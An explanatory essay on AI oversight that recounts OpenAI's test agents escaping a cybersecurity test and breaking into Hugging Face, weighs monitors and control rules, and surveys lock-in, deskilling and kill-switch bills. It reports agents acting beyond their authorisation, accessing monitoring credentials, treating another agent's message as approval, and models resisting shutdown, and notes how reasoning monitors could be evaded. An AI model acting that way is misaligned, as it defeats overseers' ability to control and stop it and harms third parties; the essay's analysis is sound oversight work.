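| 5 July | After agents' activity knocks out an internal service, staff open a security incident. They find signs that someone has taken administrator-level control of the service, and take it offline. |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume. |
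| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion has affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate and to begin stopping the tests. |
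| 20 July | OpenAI traces the intrusion to its own models and informs Hugging Face. |

OpenAI told the public the next day, ten weeks after the first message and nearly eight weeks after one of its own teams had seen the message board in use.

Part of the problem was a lack of capacity. OpenAI did not monitor these tests with the AI systems it already used on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, which read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The agents were back on the internet for eleven days before OpenAI detected anything suspicious, and in that time they broke into another company's systems.

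More review capacity, however, would not have prevented the failure on 27 June. The security tool worked, and the responders correctly identified both the test and the message board, but the on-call staff then made the wrong decision. Information also failed to reach the leaders who handled the July incident. According to OpenAI, they did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered, although one team had seen the board in May and responders had found it again in June.

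Staff could easily have mistaken signs of an attack during the test for the test working as intended, because ExploitGym asks agents to attack computer systems. The decision to resume on 7 July is harder to excuse, since by then staff had evidence that something had seized control of a working internal service. They had repaired the weaknesses they knew about but had not worked out what the agents were doing. The dates alone do not show whether commercial pressure influenced either decision.

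OpenAI accepted slightly more blame in its shorter account than in its technical report. In the report, the company wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response"; in the shorter account, it wrote that they should have. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concluded that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The article also noted that Anthropic and Meta had since reported break-ins by their own models during tests.

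There is little outside evidence about these decisions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the part of the incident from 7 to 13 July. That period begins on the day the tests resumed and leaves out the sighting in May, the decision on 27 June and most of the July security response. On those points, the public has to rely on OpenAI's description of its own conduct.

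OpenAI's remedies address both kinds of failure. To increase capacity, it now requires AI to monitor all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It has promised clearer rules on who must respond to a warning, who may stop a test and who may approve a restart. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold at the end of August.

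The most important change is that when the monitors raise one of the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, staff apparently needed a reason to stop the test rather than a reason to let it continue. The new rule would have required a pause if the June alert had counted as severe enough, because responders had confirmed that the activity was real.

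Even this rule is slow compared with the agents. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects something worrying, and staff then have another 30 minutes to decide. At the average rate of that weekend in July, about 350 events would be recorded in that hour. OpenAI is working on a system that stops tests automatically if staff do not respond, and it aims eventually to shut down severe cases without waiting for a person.

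### Can AI supervise AI?

The reviewers don't have to be human. AI monitors can read everything an agent does, at any hour and at close to the agent's own speed. They also run on the same kind of hardware as the agents, and if a company's monitoring capacity grows 4.6-fold along with its agents, the share of agent activity that gets reviewed stays the same.

When OpenAI tested this idea on the records of the incident, it found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Under the 30-minute rule, that would have been ample time to stop the test. A separate system that reviews agents' actions would have flagged many of the dangerous ones.

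These results are promising, but they come from OpenAI's own tests on an incident it had already studied. The company used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitoring for this type of behaviour. If the current monitors include those improvements, the test overstates how well they would detect a new kind of incident. The agents also made detection easier by writing down what they were doing, including a remark that the attack was "arguably unauthorized". A monitor that relies on written reasoning would have less evidence if a model left such remarks out.

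False alarms limit how much work a monitor can save. Suppose agents take a million actions a day, ten of them dangerous, and a monitor catches nine of the ten but also flags one in every thousand harmless actions. People then have about 1,009 alerts to review instead of a million actions, but only nine of the alerts are real. At 30 minutes per alert, reviewing them all would take about 500 hours of work a day, and tired staff would start to dismiss them. If the monitor flagged only one in 100,000 harmless actions, there would be about 19 alerts, which one person could review in a long day.

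An AI monitor may also share the weaknesses of the AI it supervises. During the Hugging Face incident, one agent hesitated to run code on the company's systems because it was unauthorised, but then treated another agent's message telling it to go ahead as permission. A monitor reads the same sort of text, so it too might accept a confident claim that somebody has approved an action. Other agents refused to join in, so models differ in how easily they can be persuaded. Using a different model as the monitor might help, though two models trained on similar data could still make the same mistake.

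Agents can supervise themselves to some extent by stopping when they are unsure. Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, although the company cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. OpenAI's agents rarely gave up. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Reviewers with limited time could have concentrated on those 198 tasks, 22% of the test, and found most of the trouble, although this is much easier to see afterwards.

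People have less to read when AI does the first round of checking, but they still need to check the monitoring itself. They have to know which activities the monitors cover, since OpenAI's best monitors were not running where the company needed them. They also have to test the monitors with planted examples of misbehaviour, including kinds their designers did not anticipate. The monitors must also be inaccessible to the agents. Axios reported that OpenAI's agents were able to read 956 stored secrets inside the company, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

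A person who receives an alert must be able to understand the evidence and have the authority to stop the agent's work. If the person can only ask another AI whether the alert is serious, that AI is making the decision, even if the person is formally responsible for it. A company that expands its use of agents because monitors are watching them comes to depend on those monitors. If the monitors fail, its staff cannot take over the monitoring, so the company must either stop the agents or let them run unmonitored.

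## Why is an AI system hard to remove once people depend on it?

People depend on an AI system, such as a company's AI monitors, when removing it would cause serious harm because no working substitute is ready. Organisations rarely become dependent through a single decision, and they tend to notice it late. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British technology policy scholar David Collingridge gave the classic explanation of why technologies become hard to control. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't yet know what harm it will do. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his conclusion that once the harm is apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

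*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. By the time the pollution was obvious, so much other technology had been built around the car that changing it meant changing many things at once. Collingridge therefore advised making decisions whose mistakes people can find quickly and undo at little cost.

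Croy objects that the advice to keep decisions correctable relies on the foresight that Collingridge says nobody has. Correctability costs money, and a developer who can't predict the harm can't tell how much to spend on it. But people are seldom completely ignorant of a technology's effects. Croy notes that the effects of the electric car were far easier to forecast in 1990 than those of the car were in 1908, and he recommends that at least some of the options under development be correctable. Similarly, a manager who can't predict every mistake an AI eligibility system will make can still predict that caseworkers who leave won't be available to take over from it.

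### Lock-in and its critics

Economists use the term lock-in for a technology that persists because switching away has become costly, even if a better choice exists. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Once one side gets well ahead by chance, everybody joins it. That side may not be the better one, and a small reward for individual drivers who switch would not change the outcome. The cause is *increasing returns*, meaning that a choice becomes more valuable as more people make it. An AI system can become more valuable in this way when its users' corrections improve it, or when other companies build software that works with it.

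Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, reproduces an example of Arthur's in which the value of each technology depends on how many people have already adopted it:

| Previous adopters | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of A to the next adopter | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Value of B to the next adopter | 4 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

A is worth 10 to the first adopter and B is worth 4, so the first adopter chooses A. That makes A slightly better, so the next adopter chooses it too. After 90 adopters, A is worth 19. B is still worth 4 because nobody has tried it, though it would have been worth 31 with 90 adopters of its own.

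With the same numbers, a late correction costs more than an early one. Suppose a government wants people to use B and pays each new adopter just enough to make up the difference. If it begins at the start, it must pay the first adopter 6 and each later one slightly less, until B catches up after 20 adopters, for a total of about 63. If it waits until 90 people have adopted A, it must pay the first adopter 15 and continue through 50 adopters, for a total of about 383.

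Paul David, an economic historian, identified three conditions that together produce lock-in: parts that have to fit one another, increasing returns, and investments that are hard to reverse, including people's training. Railway track meets all three. The British engineer George Stephenson took the gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches from horse-drawn coal tramways, and over half the world's railway routes still use it, although most engineers have favoured something wider. Railways have replaced all the original equipment, but they did so piece by piece, and each new piece had to fit the rest. An office could likewise buy a new AI model every year and stay just as dependent, because each model has to fit the same data and procedures.

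Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the best-known critics of this theory, accept in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that early choices have lasting effects and that people often come to regret choices that were reasonable at the time. They dispute only the claim that markets commonly make mistakes that people could have avoided or could still correct at a profit. In Arthur's example, a company that owned B could sell it below cost at first and make the money back later. For the QWERTY keyboard, the standard example of lock-in, they cite studies that found its rival, the Dvorak keyboard, to have an advantage of at most 2 to 6%. If retraining typists costs more than that advantage is worth, keeping QWERTY is sensible.

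Puffert replies that people usually can't foresee how a new technology will turn out, so the owner of B may not know that it is worth promoting. But the critics concede that a choice can be reasonable when it is made and later become regrettable and expensive to change. That concession is enough to raise a concern about controlling AI, because the director of the benefits office faces exactly this problem. The critics' remedy also depends on someone who would profit from the alternative. A rival vendor might cut its prices to replace one AI system with another, but no vendor makes that kind of profit by keeping trained caseworkers in reserve.

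### Controllers who are unwilling to act

In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply to AI a method that engineers use in safety-critical industries. STAMP, the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes, treats safety as keeping the control loop between a controller and a process working. STPA is the accompanying technique for finding the ways this loop can fail.

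Barrett and colleagues describe a scenario in which the controllers know that they should take an AI system offline or restrict it, but are unwilling to do so, even though the command might well work. They class this as a failure in how the controller chooses actions, and give economic, operational, political and psychological reasons for it. Their list of scenarios is meant to prompt safety staff to look for problems, and they don't estimate how common this one is.

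The economic reason is that the company loses revenue as soon as it shuts the system down, whereas the harm from keeping the system running is uncertain and may fall on someone else. The operational reason is that a shutdown interrupts services, often for the people it is supposed to protect, as it would in the benefits office.

Removing an AI system interrupts work for longer when an office has redesigned the work around it. An office that automates claims may store a score where a caseworker used to keep notes, and split each claim into steps that suit the software. A person who takes over a refused claim then can't see why it was refused. The office has to find staff and rebuild its records and forms before people can do the job again.

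People outside the office that uses an AI system can also be politically invested in keeping it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how groups with an interest in a technology's survival form around it and obstruct later attempts to control it. For an AI system, these groups might include suppliers, consultants and the minister who announced the savings from it. Genus and Stirling write that Collingridge also blamed experts for being unduly optimistic and serving the large organisations that commission their work.

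A controller who is reluctant to admit a mistake may not recognise that a shutdown is needed. Barrett and colleagues point out that people who have committed money and reputation to a project are biased against seeing its problems. A new director who did not choose the system may find it easier to judge.

### A shutdown that costs more every year

Staff losses are easier to quantify. As an invented example, suppose an office has 100 people who can assess claims by hand when it automates the work. Each can handle 10 claims a day, and 900 claims arrive every day. If the office loses 15% of these people each year and replaces none, it has 100 × 0.85ⁿ left after n years.

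| Years after automation | People who can do the work | Claims left undone each day in a shutdown | Backlog after 20 working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 85 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 72 | 178 | 3,600 |
| 3 | 61 | 286 | 5,700 |
| 4 | 52 | 378 | 7,600 |
| 5 | 44 | 456 | 9,100 |

The director has the same legal power to order a shutdown in every row. At the start, she could shut the system down for a month without delaying any claims. Five years later, a month-long shutdown would leave about 9,100 claims waiting, although nobody has changed the rules or the software.

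The early losses are easy to miss. The office needs only 90 people to keep up if the system is shut down, so the first ten departures make no difference. If the system also works well for a year or two, keeping spare staff looks wasteful. Barrett and colleagues describe a similar error, in which people take a period without accidents as proof that their precautions were unnecessary.

Rebuilding is harder than the table suggests, because only the remaining staff can train recruits. After five years the office needs 46 recruits to get back to 90 staff. If the 44 experienced people spend half their time on training, they can assess only about 220 claims a day until the recruits are ready. The director would probably have to keep the faulty system running in the meantime. She might reduce the shortfall by asking former staff to return, borrowing people from other offices or handling only the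 urgent claims, but it would be larger if the remaining staff were out of practice.

### Withdrawing alone

A company that can afford to shut down a flawed AI system may still not want to do so alone. Suppose that ten insurers use the same flawed claims system. Each year, it saves each user $10 million, but each insurer's use also damages public trust, which costs all ten insurers $1.5 million each. When all ten use it, each saves $10 million and loses $15 million, leaving it $5 million worse off than if none did. An insurer that withdraws alone gives up its $10 million saving and still loses $13.5 million because of the other nine, so it would stay, even though all ten would be better off leaving together.

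An agreement to stop using the system would also be fragile. If nine insurers withdrew, the tenth could gain $8.5 million by keeping it, so somebody would have to enforce the agreement. Railways changing gauge have an easier problem, because a railway gains little from keeping the old gauge after its neighbours have converted. They mainly need to agree on a date and pay for the work. Some dependence on AI is probably of this easier kind, such as dependence on a shared data format that everyone would gladly replace if the others did. Where the system gives each user an advantage over its rivals, an agreement to stop using it will also need enforcement.

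Competition can also leave companies with fewer alternatives to switch to. Genus and Stirling report Collingridge's observation that rivals may put all their effort into improving the same technology and stop exploring others.

### Do people lose skills when AI does the work?

The staffing example assumes that anyone who stays can still do the job. The best-known evidence against this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI to spot growths in late 2021. Equipment at the centres turned the AI on automatically on some days and off on others, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three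 months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they began using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. This fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

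This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the fall in the detection rate. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each examination took. Most of the fall came from five endoscopists whose detection rate had been unusually high, at 37.5%. Some of that rate may have been due to chance, in which case it would have dropped anyway. Even with AI switched on, the detection rate in the second period was 25.3%, below the rate before AI arrived, which could mean that the patients or working conditions had changed.

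*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises further objections from critics. One is that the drop in the average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy was not statistically significant. This objection is weak, because the number fell by about a fifth, roughly the same proportion as the main result, and the measure is noisier. A stronger objection is that doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before.

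A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, which doesn't require a laboratory test.

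| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before AI. The two studies could both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary, which would be good news for anyone planning to withdraw a system. However, most of the Norwegian doctors used AI for only about 70 to 110 colonoscopies, and three of the inexperienced ones performed 25 or fewer after its removal. The trial can't show what happens after ten years of use, or to doctors who have never worked without AI.

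Experiments outside medicine have found that people can perform worse in the short term after losing AI help. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), participants who had AI help with 12 problems did better than the others until the researchers took it away, then solved fewer problems and skipped more. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone, although people who ask for help may differ from those who don't. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study of high-school mathematics in which unrestricted AI reduced students' later performance, while a tutor designed to guide their work largely avoided the problem. None of this establishes lasting skill loss. The bigger problem may be that staff leave and nobody learns the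 work in their place, which can be observed without an experiment.

### When institutions no longer need people

Dependence on AI would be a much larger concern across a whole society than in one office. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a possible future in which AI gets very good at achieving goals that people can measure, while many things they care about are hard to measure. For example, a police force can reduce reported crime by preventing crime or by discouraging people from reporting it. As AI pursues such measures more effectively, companies and governments may look increasingly successful while serving people less well. Christiano expects no clear moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, and a country that slowed down alone would fall behind.

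He also describes a more sudden danger. Training may produce some systems that seek influence and behave well because that is how they gain it. A war, cyberattack or natural disaster could then cause automated systems to fail together, when people depend on them too heavily to remove them. This scenario rests on the further assumption that training does produce such systems and that people fail to find them. The measurement problem doesn't depend on hidden motives, and organisations already have it without AI.

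*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, extends the argument to the economy, the state and culture. People influence these institutions deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because the institutions need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do nearly all of this work more cheaply, institutions lose a strong reason to look after people, and competition may favour institutions that spend less on doing so. This could happen without any AI system rebelling, and every step might look like an ordinary efficiency improvement.

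One objection is that owners, voters and courts would keep their powers. Shareholders could still dismiss a board, and voters could tax AI companies and share out the proceeds. A group can also have great political influence while doing little paid work, as retired people do.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that power in one institution helps shape the others. Companies that grow rich from AI can influence legislation and public opinion, so voters may find it harder to correct the economy just when they most need to. People may also rely on AI to understand laws and policies that have become too complicated for them. Christiano gives a similar answer about investors, who might still hold shares in very profitable companies while their advisers mislead them about what their money achieves. As for retired people, they live in countries that still need everyone else's work.

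These replies show how formal powers might lose their practical value, as the director's right to order a shutdown did, but not that they must. An owner with a trustworthy AI adviser could ask whether she was losing influence and what to do about it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI systems loyal to their users would not be enough, because each user would still face competition. The ten insurers are in this position, since they understand their problem but none can leave on its own. But governments do sometimes enforce agreements that companies can't keep by themselves, and a slow change gives them more chances to do so.

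Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that handing decisions to AI does not in itself disempower people, since they may keep real decision rights, ways to replace the systems, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. They call for separate evidence at each step from delegation to permanent loss. *Gradual Disempowerment* depends most on the claim that AI will replace nearly all human work, including governing, and that step has the least evidence so far. As long as people staff the tax offices, courts and police, a government that ignored them would risk losing the workers it needs to carry out its orders.

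## Who can switch off an AI system, and what would the switch stop?

A government can stop an AI system only if someone who controls the computers running it carries out the order. There is no single button, although politicians often talk of a "kill switch". How much an order can stop depends mainly on who holds copies of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

### A stop order in three arrangements

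Many people use AI models through servers that the developer controls. Each request goes to the company's data centre, where the model computes a reply, a step called inference. In this arrangement, the developer can switch the model off by stopping inference. Customers everywhere would lose access at once, and any agent that relies on the model would halt the next time it needed a decision.

The agent's earlier actions keep having effects after a shutdown. A rented server runs until somebody closes the account, and a program that the model wrote last month works without the model. The wholesaler's unwanted orders kept arriving for much the same reason. A sudden stop can also do damage. If an agent is stopped after moving half of a company's customer records to a new database, somebody has to work out which records it moved. Products that use the model also stop working, unless their makers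 can switch to another model.

This kind of switch has already worked on two leading models. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. The department had learned that Amazon researchers could get round Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The department lifted the controls later that month and Anthropic restored the models. The stop was effective and reversible, but much broader than the government had asked for, because a company can exclude only the groups it can identify.

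In the second arrangement, a developer licenses a copy of the model to a cloud company or to a large customer such as a bank, and that company or customer controls the switch. The developer's contract may let it demand a shutdown, but turning off its own servers would not stop the licensed copy.

Operators often spread a model over several data centres so that the service survives a fire or a power cut. This design can also keep the model running when a government orders only some of the data centres to close. Suppose a cloud company runs a model in six data centres, each at 60% of its capacity. If a government closes two of them, software sends their work to the other four, which then run at 90%, and customers may notice nothing. Closing a third data centre would push demand to 120% of the remaining capacity. Some requests would fail, but the model would still be running in the other three.

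To stop the system completely, the operator has to disable it at all six sites, along with any software that restarts it automatically. If some sites are abroad, a government may need another government's help. Backup copies of the weights will probably remain in storage, and finished programs will keep working. A bank that runs its own copy could lose fraud checks and customer service on the same day, and the developer may not know which of the bank's processes use the model.

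Nobody can switch off every copy of an open-weight model once other people have downloaded it. The weights are an ordinary computer file, and anyone who has the file can run the model without contacting the publisher. The publisher can delete the original, change the licence for later users and turn off its own servers, but this doesn't delete the copies on other people's disks. The publisher also can't find every copy, because people pass copies on and publish modified versions under other names.

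Recalling faulty cars does some good with every car that comes back, but recalling a downloaded AI model does much less good unless everyone complies. If 10,000 people have downloaded a model and 99% delete it, 100 copies remain, and any of their owners can publish it again. Even if all 10,000 people deleted it, nobody could confirm that they had.

An order could still reduce how much people use the model. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so many users rent access from cloud companies, which can obey an order. Those users would lose the service, but people with their own copies and machines could carry on. This would do more to limit careless use than to stop a determined criminal. A developer that wants to be able to withdraw a model therefore has to decide this before it publishes the weights. It can offer access through its own servers first and publish the weights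 later, but once they are published, it can't limit access to its own servers.

### Slowing, suspending and stopping

An order can also ask for less than a complete stop, or for much more.

| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| Throttling | Part of the work, by limiting requests or computing power | Every task, but more slowly |
| Suspending access | Requests from certain accounts or from all customers | The model, including any use by the developer's own staff |
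| Stopping one model | All new output from that model on the operator's machines | Other models, and copies that other people hold |
| Shutting down a data centre | Everything in the building, including unrelated services | Copies of the model in other data centres |

Throttling can give people time to think. At a tenth of their speed, the agents that broke into Hugging Face would have generated about 35 recorded events an hour, few enough for one person to follow in real time. But each action would have been just as harmful, so throttling is a poor response to an attack that needs only a few steps.

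Suspending customers' access would not have stopped the agents in that case, because they were working for OpenAI itself. Shutting down a data centre would have stopped any agents running inside it, along with everything else there. In a Russian report on British proposals for an emergency button, Antipov (2026) described shutting down a whole data centre as the extreme case.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

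Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a federal power of this kind in the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The bill, H.R. 9917, was introduced in the House on 23 July and has not become law.

The duties would apply to AI systems whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power, at current US cloud prices. A company would be covered only if it runs such a system, gives outsiders access through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. If cloud prices halved, a system that had needed $150 million of computing would count as a $75 million system and could fall outside the law, although it would be no less capable. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions every year, which would give it a chance to correct this.

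Large developers that host their own models would be covered, and so might a cloud company that earned enough from hosting someone else's model. A bank that ran a copy of a model only for its own staff would not be covered, and neither, probably, would a company that published weights without hosting the model. However, when the department updates the definitions, it would have to consider how developers make weights available.

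Companies would have to maintain the ability to stop inference, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. They would also have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after becoming aware of it. Any of these events would count, provided it happened outside structured testing:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
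- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The last event requires no minimum level of harm. One of the bill's examples is a system that disobeys its operator in a "high-stakes context", and the coding system that deleted a company's live database might qualify. The trigger is therefore nearly as broad as the EU Code's definition of loss of control.

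After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to act, but would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The response would have to be proportionate. The company would have to preserve the weights and records, notify users as far as practical, and confirm that it had obeyed the order. The department would then verify that it had.

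Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes a graduated framework, from slowing a system down to shutting it off, but the text of the bill would only require the department to *consider* requiring one. The possible measures include throttling, disabling a single capability, suspension, full shutdown, and moving dependent work to a backup or an earlier version. Officials would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

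The maximum penalty is $2 million for each day of an ordinary violation and $20 million for each day of disobeying an emergency order. A company with the minimum $500 million in annual revenue earns about $1.4 million a day, so the larger fine would be ruinous. A company with more than $7.3 billion in annual revenue earns over $20 million a day and might find it cheaper to pay the fine for a while than to stop selling. The bill also exempts a violation that results from a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of finding it. If the exemption covers a switch that fails when the government orders its use, it would be far too generous in an emergency.

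Lieu's announcement presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face break-in and to the problem with Anthropic's models in June. Neither would clearly have triggered an emergency order. The break-in began during a test, and the bill excludes structured testing. Homeland Security could argue that the agents were no longer part of a test once they attacked another company, since the bill defines red-teaming, or adversarial testing, as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill also excludes "other structured testing", which it doesn't define. In the June case, researchers had found a weakness in the safeguards. That is evidence of a risk, but an emergency order would require a covered incident that had already occurred.

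The drafting date may explain part of the mismatch, since the text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. An order could hardly have stopped the break-in anyway, because it ended a week before OpenAI traced it to its own models.

### Kennedy, Newsom and the British government

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require developers to maintain a shutdown mechanism but leave them in control of it, according to Dmytro Syzov (2026), in a Ukrainian explainer on AI kill switches. The bill would ensure that a switch exists, but it would not give anyone the power to overrule a company that is reluctant to use it.

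On 15 September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators expected none of the AI bills then before them to move. The next day, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass his kill switch bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if one senator objects. The request failed (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul objected, arguing that Congress could kill innovation if it acted before it understood the technology (Anadolu Agency, 2026, in Turkish). The bill can still go through the ordinary process. Representative Tom Kean introduced a bill with the same name in the House on 24 September (McEachran, *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, 2026).

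California Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September that revived an idea from a bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026). The order asked experts to consider a "kill switch" but did not create one, CBS News reported in *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

Their recommendations appeared on 18 November and went much further. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes a plan under which companies would develop verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could use this power when a company refused to contain a dangerous system, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to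 Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). The experts also want companies to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. None of this is law yet, but legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on "real shutdown authority".

Members of Britain's House of Lords called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems, as reported by Kelly (2026) in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The Cabinet Office rejected the idea on 11 September, replying that the country "cannot simply turn AI off", according to Lloyd (2026) in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) summarised the government's reasoning that blocking a model in Britain would achieve little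 if it stayed available elsewhere, or if developers abroad built the same thing.

Ministers have not changed their minds since. On 7 December, Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, had warned that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models.

### Would a mandatory switch help?

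Supporters want companies to have a working switch before they need it. In Lieu's announcement, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI points out that no law guarantees that the largest developers can shut their systems down. Developers that host their own models can turn off servers, as Anthropic did in June. It is less clear whether, within an hour, they can also find every internal copy, stop the agents using it, and tell customers what will break, though a company could find out by practising.

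The federal bill does not explicitly require anyone to practise shutdowns, although Homeland Security might add that requirement through its rules. California's experts would require developers to show that their shutdown procedures work. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* recommends that organisations record who can disable each important system, how long it takes and what else would stop working, then run a live drill where they can. These steps would also help customers whose supplier receives a shutdown order, since customers that depend on a model may otherwise press the supplier to keep it running.

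The other main argument for a dedicated law is that it would make legal authority clear. Lieu complains that the government had to use an export law "awkwardly" in June. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, took the episode as evidence that companies and the public need a more stable system of regulation. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warned that until Congress acts, developers can lose their main products with little notice. With a dedicated law, developers would at least know who may give an order and on what grounds.

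It could also make abuse easier. A hostile administration might use a minor incident to punish a company it disliked, and the federal bill's loss-of-control trigger is broad enough to cover many minor incidents. The company could petition the Secretary within 48 hours, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime, and the petition would fail automatically if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision, so a wrongful shutdown could last for weeks.

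Defenders of the bill can reply that officials have already caused a shutdown without it, and that the bill would require the Secretary to explain each order to Congress. That is a fair answer to people who prefer the present arrangement, but it doesn't justify the bill's vague trigger or slow appeal. Congress could narrow the trigger and speed up the appeal.

Opponents also worry that criminals or a foreign state could seize the switch and cut off millions of users. Most of this danger exists already, because developers need ways to stop their own services. A remote control in a government office would add to it. The federal bill avoids this added danger by having orders go to the company, whose staff would check that they were genuine before carrying them out. However, the law would still rely on the cooperation of profit-driven companies, as the German broadcaster DW observed.

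The AI system might not cooperate either. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that some models in experiments have interfered with attempts to shut them down. Researchers dispute whether this reflects a drive for self-preservation or just how the models handled conflicting instructions. Syzov similarly says that the Hugging Face incident does not show that the agents wanted to escape human control. Engineers can design a better switch without settling this dispute. It should work from outside the model, cutting off computing power and access, rather than rely on the model to obey a request.

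The argument about foreign rivals is strongest for a country like Britain. If a model runs in the United States, a British order could block local users but not stop the model. A foreign government can also cut off British users, and the June controls applied specifically to foreign nationals. Kelly reports the view that British firms should therefore rely less on foreign technology. But the government's argument doesn't cover a harmful system that runs in a British data centre. Stopping that system could prevent damage even if a similar model remained available abroad.

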